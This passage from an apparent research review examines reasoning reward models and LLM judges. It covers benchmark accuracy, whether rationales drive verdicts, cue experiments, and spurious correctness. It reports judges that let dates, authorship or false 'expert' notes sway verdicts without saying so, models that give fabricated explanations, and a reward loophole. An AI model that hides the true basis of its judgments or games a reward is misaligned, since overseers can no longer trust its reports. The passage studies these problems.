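Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the best of several answers whose ranking is known. *RewardBench* (2024) works this way, and its "reasoning" questions are mostly math and code. By 2025 many models scored above 90% on it, and it was doubtful that a high score meant a model was useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the models were used to train a policy. The same paper introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human preferences and another, PPE Correctness, based on tasks with checkable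 answers.

RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content and is unaffected by differences in style. Chen and colleagues used it to compare their judges with many others. The table shows the scalar model with the highest average score and two 32B versions of RM-R1, one built on an ordinary Qwen model and the other on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard items |
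|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 44.8 |
| RM-R1 on ordinary Qwen | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 70.4 |
| RM-R1 on distilled Qwen | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 76.7 |

The reasoning judges lead by a wide margin in math and code and by less in chat, with little difference in safety. On the hard items, the scalar model scored below chance. Random errors wouldn't produce that, so some feature of the rejected answers probably raised their scores, most likely style, given what the benchmark tests. On RewardBench, however, the same scalar model scored 95.1%, compared with 91.4% for the better RM-R1 version.

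JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of answers to knowledge, reasoning, math and coding questions. Whitehouse and colleagues used the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and counted a judge as right only if it chose the better answer whichever one came first, so random guessing would score about 25%. J1 scored 60.0% at 70 billion parameters, compared with 48.6% for the Llama model it started from. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model without special training as a judge, scored 68.9%. The comparison included no scalar models.

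*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human-written prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it, and its scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in practice. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, math, precise instructions, safety and ties. Outside the ties section, a judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The papers on DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, RRM and J1 all use older benchmarks, so they don't show whether these models would keep their advantage over scalar models on RewardBench 2.

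Small score differences on any of these tests mean little. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1's 8B version with two reward schemes, one giving 0 for a wrong verdict and the other a negative reward. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the two schemes should produce the same advantages. Yet the model trained with the negative reward scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench and 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench. These differences are probably mostly chance variation between training runs, and many reported improvements are no larger.

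### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

We can't tell what reasoning adds by comparing RM-R1 with INF-ORM, because the two also differ in size, starting model and training data. A fair test would compare models that differ only in whether they reason.

RRM came closest. It trained a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same data and starting models, but DirectJudge gives its verdict immediately.

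| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points on math and code for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger one. Its effect elsewhere was mixed. The smaller model lost 4.8 points on safety, and the larger one lost 4.0 on hard chat questions. The overall improvement at 32B was only 0.8 points.

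Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison using the 32B Qwen model. When trained to output only the verdict, it averaged 77.4% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. With the full RM-R1 method, it averaged 81.2%, gaining 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. But RM-R1 had also learned from rationales by Claude and o3, which contain knowledge that the labels alone don't. A version trained by reinforcement learning without those rationales scored 90.8% on RewardBench, almost the same as the 90.9% for verdict-only training. The researchers report this breakdown only for RewardBench, so it's unclear how much of the larger gain on RMB came from reasoning and how much from the stronger teachers.

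The starting model can matter more than either. Moving from the 7B to the 32B version of RM-R1 raised the average from 73.9% to 81.2%, nearly twice the gain from reasoning. The 7B version was less accurate than Skywork-Reward, an 8B scalar model that averaged 77.5%. On RM-Bench, replacing the ordinary Qwen model with the distilled one added 11.6 points in math, though the distilled version did worse on RMB.

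A similar comparison helps separate the sources of J1's gains. On RM-Bench, the 70B version scored 82.7% and its starting model 69.5%. The same Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with no training as a judge, scored 80.8%, so general practice in reasoning can produce most of a gain that size. On JudgeBench, distillation didn't help, and J1 scored 14 points higher than the distilled model. EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge trained on the same synthetic pairs by a simpler method, was only 3.4 points behind J1. The training pairs therefore seem to have mattered more on JudgeBench than the switch to full reinforcement learning.

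### Writing about an answer and working it out

The DeepSeek results at first seem to contradict this. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same Gemma 2 27B and on the same preference pairs as DeepSeek-GRM. On PPE Correctness, where reasoning should help most, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. On the benchmark's Python programming pairs, the scalar model was right 68.8% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM wrote criteria and critiques but was right only 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

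The generative judge did better on the other kind of task, scoring 69.0% on RMB against the scalar model's 57.9%, and 86.0% on RewardBench against 81.7%. Its whole advantage on RMB came from questions about harmful content. Even this comparison isn't well controlled, because DeepSeek-GRM had additional training on about a million general instruction examples. Several public scalar models also score above 90% on RewardBench's safety questions, so this one's weakness may be due more to its training data than to a limitation of scalar models in general.

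On checkable tasks, DeepSeek-GRM could compare an answer with a correct solution but could not reliably find the solution itself. When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. RM-R1 is instructed to solve the problem first, and RRM started from models that were already good at solving problems. On PPE's math pairs, RRM's 32B version was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

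This suggests that the benefit on math and code comes from working out the answer. Writing criteria and commenting on how well an answer meets them can produce just as much readable text without making the verdict more accurate. A worked solution is also easier for someone inspecting a reward to check than a comment that the logic is "mostly correct".

### What the researchers say about interpretability

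These projects mainly aimed for accuracy, but several papers also present the reasoning as a way to understand the judge. Chen and colleagues call RM-R1's reasoning traces "highly interpretable and coherent" and say that the judge faithfully follows its own rubrics. Their evidence is a case study in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, while Answer B explains seven and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

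A judge trained without the Claude and o3 rationales preferred A for its relevance, coverage and clear organization. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, criticized A for listing "vision loss" and "painful red or yellow skin lesions" as symptoms, and chose B, in agreement with the label. The researchers present this as a judgment based on content. A reader can check that content, and the criticism about vision loss is wrong, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. Answer A also lists jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, both well-known signs of the disease, which B leaves out. The example shows that RM-R1 writes reasons specific enough for an inspector to find errors in them, but it is weak evidence that the reasons are good. It also doesn't test whether the accuracy criterion decided the verdict, since B's fuller explanations might have been enough.

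*Reward Reasoning Model* describes generative reward models in general as producing "interpretable and faithful feedback". Its analysis of how its own model, RRM, reasons consists of example outputs and counts of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Signs of self-checking appeared in 63% of RRM's outputs, compared with 53% for the model it was trained from. Training clearly changed how RRM writes, but the counts don't show whether self-checking ever changed a verdict.

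Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use DeepSeek-GRM's principles to compile a readable list of a language model's weaknesses, by collecting the criteria on which it keeps losing to another model. They leave this to future work, and one of their examples shows why the list would need checking. Two programs are supposed to compute a number sequence, but only the second is correct. One of DeepSeek-GRM's three sampled rationales attributes a mistake to both programs, quotes the correct line as the faulty one and gives each program 8 points. The other two identify the real bug and score the programs 5 to 9 and 7 to 10. The totals are 20 for the first program and 27 for the second, so the correct program wins even though one of the three rationales is false.

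To filter out such rationales, the team trained a meta reward model that scores each of the judge's outputs so that only the best ones count toward the total. With 32 samples, this raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 72.8. The meta reward model's training labels again came from whether the judge's scores matched the known ranking. It is itself a scalar model, and it gave the faulty rationale −15.78 and the other two 1.31 and 1.67 without explanation.

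## Does the written reasoning determine the score?

A generative reward model usually writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can affect the verdict. Experiments suggest that it often does, but that factors missing from the rationale can also affect the verdict.

When the judge is ready to give its verdict, it computes

p(verdict | request, answers, rationale)

The rationale is only one input to the verdict. The judge might have reached the same verdict without it, or a different verdict if the same rationale had appeared next to different answers. The network can also contain a preference that its output doesn't express. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), researchers flipped judges' verdicts by editing their activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. On MT-Bench, a set of chat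 answers compared by people, the probe matched the human labels 75.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the judges' own verdicts.

In the train example, a judge could write a sensible sentence about small steps and still choose B for its length. The preference for length could also lead the judge to write approvingly about B, and that text could then determine the verdict. Editing the text would then change the score, but a reader still wouldn't learn that length was the reason for it. We therefore need to know both whether the verdict depends on the text and whether the text mentions what influenced the judge.

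Researchers can test this in several ways:

- Remove the rationale or cut it short, and see whether the verdict changes.
- Replace it with a rationale that argues for the other answer.
- Hide the answers and score from the rationale alone.
- Change an irrelevant cue, such as the date on an answer, and see whether the verdict changes and whether the text mentions the cue.

None of these tests measures whether the reasons agree with the reasons people give, which *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards in training.

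### Removing the rationale

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the same judges with and without a written explanation before their decision. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent on easy pairs of answers. On hard pairs, the weaker models often got much worse, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. A strong judge may therefore not need the rationale it writes to reach its verdict.

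*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) measures this more clearly, for a model trained to pick the better of two actions in simulated household tasks. On 400 new pairs, the model was right 86.50% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.75% when it chose immediately, so reasoning first must have changed at least 23 of its choices. But the model was right on 323 pairs without reasoning, and for most of those the written reasoning probably did not determine its choice.

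Removing the written reasoning can also change a model's decisions for reasons unrelated to the reasoning's content. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. At points where it should have stayed silent, the model chose to speak 98.9% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 23.2% with it on. The model may simply work badly with reasoning off, so this difference alone doesn't show that the reasoning determines the decision. Mendi and Bent therefore also compared full reasoning with shortened reasoning and with neutral filler, which keeps the format but removes the content. They warn that tests without such controls can overstate how much a decision depends on the content of the reasoning.

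They also tried to train this dependence directly, with the reward

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if the model's full reasoning leads to a different decision than its shortened reasoning does, and 0 otherwise. The quality of the decisions hardly changed. The reward also has an obvious loophole, since a model could earn the bonus by leaning the wrong way at first and then correcting itself.

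The comparison between RRM and DirectJudge also doesn't show whether a particular rationale changed a particular verdict. The researchers trained the two judges separately, so the results show only what reasoning adds to accuracy on average.

### Replacing the rationale

*Agentic Critical Training* also inserted a plausible but false argument for the worse action and let the model continue from there. The model chose the worse action 81.75% of the time before training and 28.25% of the time after.

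The trained model judges better, but its text is in one sense a worse guide to its choices. A judge that always follows its rationale is easy to inspect, but any mistake in the rationale carries through to the reward. The ability to ignore a bad rationale reduces errors, but it also means the rationale doesn't fully explain the verdict. We can't infer from the experiment how often the model ignores its own reasoning, because a planted argument may be easier to reject than one it wrote itself. The model could also have written a correction after the planted text, in which case the complete text would still match the choice.

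*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, allows for such corrections in its definition of faithful reasoning. The output must be consistent, which means that if the model changes its position, the text has to identify the reason. Inserting a contrary argument must also change the position taken in either the reasoning or the answer.

A judge's verdict may be all but settled by the time it finishes reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that reason and then choose one of four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The researchers conclude that the judge had already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning and was only copying it out. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning concentrates a judge's probability on one score. The result shows that the verdict follows from the text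 as a whole, but not that it follows from the reasons. If a rationale ends with "so B is better", that sentence alone could determine the verdict, whatever came before it.

Asking a model afterward what influenced its output is unreliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a thought that led a model to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. It classed an answer as disclosure only if the answer acknowledged the planted thought, and otherwise as fabricated or evasive. As the title indicates, the models tended not to acknowledge it.

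### Scoring from the rationale alone

A stricter test would be to give the rationale to a second judge that can't see the answers. If the second judge gave a very different score, the rationale would be missing something that affected the first judge's score.

Researchers have mostly used weaker versions of this test. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an automated auditor that checks whether an explanation supports its verdict or score. A score from 0 to 10 passes if it is a reasonable summary of what the explanation describes. The auditor would catch a judge that praises an answer and then gives it a 2, but it is given the score before it checks the text, and several scores could be reasonable for the same text. A pass also shows only that the text and score agree, which they would even if the judge produced the score first and then generated text to match.

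Another check is whether the verdict depends on the reply being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with conversations about health, each with a criterion for the reply. Each reply was replaced with one that should have reversed the verdict, but the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When a judge gives the same verdict to two opposite replies, a rationale that cites details of one of them is unlikely to fully explain the verdict.

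### Changing an irrelevant cue

The date experiment described earlier came out of a smaller study. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They added false labels giving each text's date or source, then swapped the labels and asked again. They measured two things:

verdict shift rate = % choosing the first answer with the labels one way round − % choosing it with the labels swapped

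cue acknowledgment rate = % of explanations that mention the label

On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The 30-point difference is a net change, though the paper describes it as the share of verdicts that flipped. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. If 35 had moved toward the newer date and 5 away from it, the difference would still be 30 points, but 40 verdicts would have changed.

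Labels about the author also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points toward factual answers attributed to an expert rather than an unknown source. Gemini's shifted by 22 points toward stories attributed to a human rather than a language model. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation.

The later study by Marioriyad and colleagues extended this to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how much the two rates can differ.

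| Judge | Task | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57 |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | Education | 36 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13 |

Gender labels shifted no judge by more than about 6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs, and no explanation mentioned gender. Across all labels, the average shift was larger for stories than for factual answers (about 23 points versus 18), but explanations acknowledged the labels less often for stories (about 2% versus 10%). This is a problem for reward modeling because developers most need a learned reward for open-ended writing, where the explanations disclosed the least.

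A high acknowledgment rate also doesn't show that the judge mentioned the cue when it changed the verdict, because the rate covers all explanations. Qwen3 left the date out of 43% of its explanations on factual answers, and in principle those could include the explanations for every verdict that the date changed. Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that the judge used it either, as Qwen3's remarks about ethnicity showed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a label might prompt the judge to look harder for errors in one answer, and an error it found might then decide the verdict. A rationale describing the error would be incomplete but not false.

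Both studies used models that are now old, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) suggests that newer judges still respond to irrelevant cues. Across twelve tests, the median language model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These figures cover only the verdicts, so they don't show whether newer judges are more likely to mention the cues.

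The order of the output is a more serious limit. Both studies had the judge write its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that even when small judges began with a verdict and gave another after writing more, the two differed in only 0 to 5.5% of pairs. The cue studies are therefore good evidence that judges write convincing explanations that leave out a real influence, but they provide little evidence about a reward model that reasons first.

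### Fixing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests both the verdict and the explanation for what it calls cue invariance. If X stands for the texts, C for the irrelevant cues, r for the ranking and e for the explanation, a cue-invariant judge satisfies

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

average of φ(e) given X and C = average of φ(e) given X

where φ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as how much it echoes the label. In words, changing the cue should change neither the ranking nor the explanation.

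The researchers gave five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label of a traditional summarizing program. (This label was false for summary 2 in the main experiments.)
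- *Flip*: the same labels, swapped.
- *Placebo*: official-looking labels that carry no information.
- *Reveal-After*: swapped labels first, then a correction.

They compared an ordinary judge with one that followed a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. Under this protocol, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It cannot change the notes after that. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes, and the totals determine the ranking. The table shows the choices of one judge, Gemma 2 9B.

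| Labels | Ordinary judge: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie | Proof-Before-Preference: summary 1 / summary 2 / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 / 0 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

The labels clearly changed the ordinary judge's choices, but it's less clear why. If Gemma preferred whatever had the label "LLM", swapping the labels should have moved its choices to summary 2. But after the swap, it still chose summary 1 more often than it had without labels. The paper describes this result inconsistently, reporting almost no movement toward the swapped label in the main text and strong anchoring in an appendix. Perhaps the mere presence of labels made the judges favor the first summary.

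Ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction in Reveal-After, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. But Mistral 7B, which changed 76%, had chosen summary 1 every time under both the Truth and the Flip labels. Since its choices had not depended on the labels, it may have been reacting to being corrected.

The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), explanations written with and without labels were about 0.75 to 0.81 apart. The size of this shift is hard to interpret because it is implausibly large for two texts about the same summaries. By the paper's formula, even two texts with unrelated numerical representations would be only 0.5 apart. A simpler measure, the share of explanations whose wording leaned toward the label, was about 43% for Mistral and at most 10% for three of the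 other judges.

The researchers also padded one of the summaries with redundant text. This shifted 4% to 11% of the ordinary judges' choices toward the padded summary, but at most 2% of choices under Proof-Before-Preference. Judges that only had to consider the four criteria, without fixing their evidence first, did worst, with 9% to 14% of their choices shifted. The list of criteria may have given them more ways to justify the padding, for instance by counting it as completeness.

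Proof-Before-Preference looks much more robust on these numbers, but a large part of the effect comes from ties. Judges using it call 82% to 94% of unlabeled pairs a tie, which leaves few choices for a label to change. Ties were the right answer for these pairs. The test would be more informative on pairs that differ in quality, where a judge that called everything a tie would be useless for training. Another limitation is that the published prompt still contains both summaries and their labels, and only instructs the judge to score from the notes. Removing the summaries before the second step would test whether the notes are enough.

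The paper calls cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge that always chose the longer answer and praised its clarity would pass every label test, because its bias depends on the texts, not the labels. A judge can also fail the test even when its explanation is faithful, for example if it chooses an answer because of its date and says so.

### Do judges that reason at length disclose more?

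Evidence from question answering suggests they might. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. They looked only at cases where the cue had changed the model's answer, which avoids the problem with the acknowledgment rates above. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model.

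Disclosure depended heavily on the cue. When a black square appeared next to the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the square's influence 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models rarely or never disclosed the reply's influence.

Chua and Evans suggest that training may explain the difference between the two kinds of model. When they prompted GPT-4o to act as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the cue than to responses that admitted following it. A model trained on such scores would learn not to mention cues. DeepSeek-R1 lacked this pressure because its training mostly rewarded correct answers and ignored the reasoning. Judges trained only on outcomes lack it too. Their training can still reinforce a bad rationale, but it doesn't penalize them for honestly stating reasons that sound bad.

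Studies of reasoning models as judges are less encouraging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked a 32B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the kind of model that RRM started from, to label answers safe or unsafe. In some prompts, they added a sentence about the consequences of the model's verdicts. Without such a sentence, the judge labeled 33.1% of borderline harmful answers from one benchmark unsafe, compared with 23.3% when the prompt said that models with high safety scores would go to millions of users. That was the largest drop on the study's two safety benchmarks. On the other benchmark, the same sentence raised the share by about 2 points, and the average effect on this judge across the two was a drop of 2 to 3 points.

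Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of the judge's reasoning traces for signs that it had taken the consequences into account, and found none. The search may not have worked as intended. It used keywords such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and it would be odd if thousands of discussions of harmful content never included any of these words.

Other traces do show the influence of a cue. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), prompts falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 typically began with its own assessment, then adopted the supposed majority opinion and adjusted its criteria to support it. A reader would need the whole trace, not just the final criteria, to see this. Reasoning may also make judges less susceptible to cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were 5 to 12 points more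 consistent on difficult chat questions with thinking mode on.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and query databases before deciding whether an AI agent had completed its task. They told each judge, falsely, that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given on its own. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required, and then failed the agent anyway.

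According to a panel of language models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then reversed it to match the expert in 67% of these harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7. The stated evidence didn't determine the verdict, since it supported the opposite one. Still, this kind of error is easier to catch than GPT-4o's failure to mention dates, because the contradiction is in the text.

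Brown and colleagues also tried a checklist similar to Proof-Before-Preference. Sonnet had to work out the task's requirements and cite a specific observation for each one before passing the work. The share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%, presumably because Sonnet usually had the right evidence already. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share to 5%. But the warning also made Sonnet less likely to change its mind when the note was right. The share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

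## Are the stated reasons good ones, and can training improve them?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of spurious correctness, a right verdict with an unsound rationale. A user writes that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list. Answer B talks about the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. A judge correctly picks A, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan.

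Cue tests check whether the stated reasons influenced the judge by changing an irrelevant detail and observing the verdict. In this case, perhaps they did. The rationale would then be faithful but still bad, and a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to send bulleted lists to people who are upset.

### Why a right verdict proves so little

A judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it is much easier to be right by luck than on a difficult math problem, which has many possible wrong answers. Suppose the judge finds a sound reason for half of the pairs, gets all of those right, and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is 75%, and a third of its right verdicts are luck. Outcome-only training rewards the lucky verdicts as much as the reasoned ones. A shortcut is worse than luck because it is rewarded repeatedly. If the longer answer is better in 60% of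 the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer is rewarded 60% of the time, whatever reasons it writes.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never combined a right answer with invalid reasoning on math problems. They then checked whether judges' critiques made the same main points as the human reasons in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and explained their choice. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1, one of the reasoning judges described earlier. Wrong verdicts almost never came with a good critique.

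In one example, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The human reviewer preferred Answer A because B contained historical inaccuracies. The judge also preferred A, but it described both answers as factually correct and praised A's structure. A developer reading this rationale would get the false impression that B was accurate, and the reward would not reveal the error because the judge and the reviewer preferred the same answer.

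### Splitting reasons into points

To measure how often this happens, researchers need some standard for a good reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the reasons that people gave. For 250 HelpSteer3 pairs from each of four domains, GPT-5 split the human explanation into separate points, dropping vague remarks and repetitions. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. A judge then lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model scores how well each of these matches each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count toward only one point, so a judge can't cover the whole list with one broad remark. The result is called rationale consistency:

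rationale consistency = average of (total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human points)

One request in the dataset asks for ads for something called "Tips", with the words "count limit 100". The human reviewers preferred Answer B and made four points:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which they considered inappropriate in ads.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

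OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. O3's reasons covered three of the four points and included the claim that at least two of A's ads were 110–120 characters long, which is true and can be checked by counting. O3-mini's reasons matched none of the points. They included praise for B's label "Under 100 Characters", with no check that the ads were that short, and for B's emoji, though B has none as printed in the paper.

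The example also shows that the method can penalize a sound reason for not matching the human ones, although a match is good evidence of soundness. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. A's four ads total fewer than 100 words, so a judge that took the limit to be in words could reasonably disagree with the third point, and would lose credit for it.

Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two chose the right answer about equally often. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. A judge limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, so a score of 1 was impossible, but this limit doesn't explain most of the gap. The scores hardly depended on which language model did the matching. The models also ranked similarly on a second set of 207 creative writing pairs annotated by different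 people.

The paper calls this fault "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini had such a plan, so "spurious correctness" is a more accurate name for what the researchers measured.

### What happens to reasons that nobody rewards

The same team trained two versions of a judge with GRPO. One earned a reward only for the right verdict. The other earned

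R = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is higher when the judge's reasons match more of the human points and when the matching reasons come early in its list. It is calculated by taking each matching reason, finding the share of matches in the list up to that position, adding these shares together and dividing by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first, second and fifth reasons match. The reward is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.65. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36.

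| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 pairs | Creative writing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for reasons and verdict | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The version trained only on verdicts and the version also rewarded for its reasons became equally good at choosing the right answer, but the verdict-only version's reasons got worse during training. Rewarding reasons greatly improved them on the kind of data used in training, but only slightly on creative writing, where the score rose from 0.239 to 0.253. That version scored 0.08 higher than the verdict-only version on creative writing, so outside the training domain the reward mainly kept the reasons from getting worse.

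The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws. Outcome-only training clearly increased five of them, and the table shows the share of reasons with each of those five. The other two flaws are conclusions that don't follow from their premises and reasons that contradict the rest of the rationale.

| Flaw | Before training | Verdict only | Reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
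| Mentions only style, such as length or format | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Claims correctness without evidence | 1.1% | 12.1% | 0.2% or less |
| Claims relevance without pointing to content | 1.1% | 10.2% | 0.2% or less |
| Praises one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Can't be checked against the answers | 2.3% | 21.2% | 0.2% or less |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* takes the rise in one-sided praise to suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is possible, but the flaw rates describe only the text, not how the judge reached its decision. A one-sided reason can also be true, and the judge may instead have learned that it gets the same reward for writing less.

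For anyone inspecting rewards, the most useful change is in how specific the reasons are. Before training, 94% of the judge's reasons cited concrete evidence. The share fell to 45% after verdict-only training and rose to 99% after training with the reward for reasons. Part of that rise was predictable, because GPT-5 had removed vague remarks from the human points, so vague reasons had nothing to match.

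Specific reasons can still be wrong. In one example that the paper presents as a success, a user wants to stop a code-conversion tool from adding certain lines. According to the human reviewers, Answer A recommends an option that doesn't exist. The judge trained on reasons wrote that the option exists but does something else. The paper counts this as a match, so its matching was loose enough to reward a reason that contradicts the human one about a basic fact. It also counts a remark that A doesn't warn about manual adjustments as a match for the reviewers' point that A's method is too broad.

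### Equal accuracy, different policies

Bad reasons would matter less if they had no effect on the policy. Lai and colleagues tested this with three measures:

- Label accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reason.
- The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right, so it equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

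On HelpSteer3, the reasoning judge RRM had an accuracy of 74.7% and spurious correctness of 59.0%. Its fidelity score, the share of all its judgments that were right for an accepted reason, is therefore 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%. The name "fidelity" is a little misleading, because the score measures whether the reasons are sound, not whether they influenced the verdict.

The team compared RRM, which has 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3-14B, a general model with no special training as a judge.

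| | RRM 32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human preferences | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training a policy that started from Qwen3-8B. The policy received +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, math, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM got much worse. Accuracy on the three benchmarks did not predict this decline.

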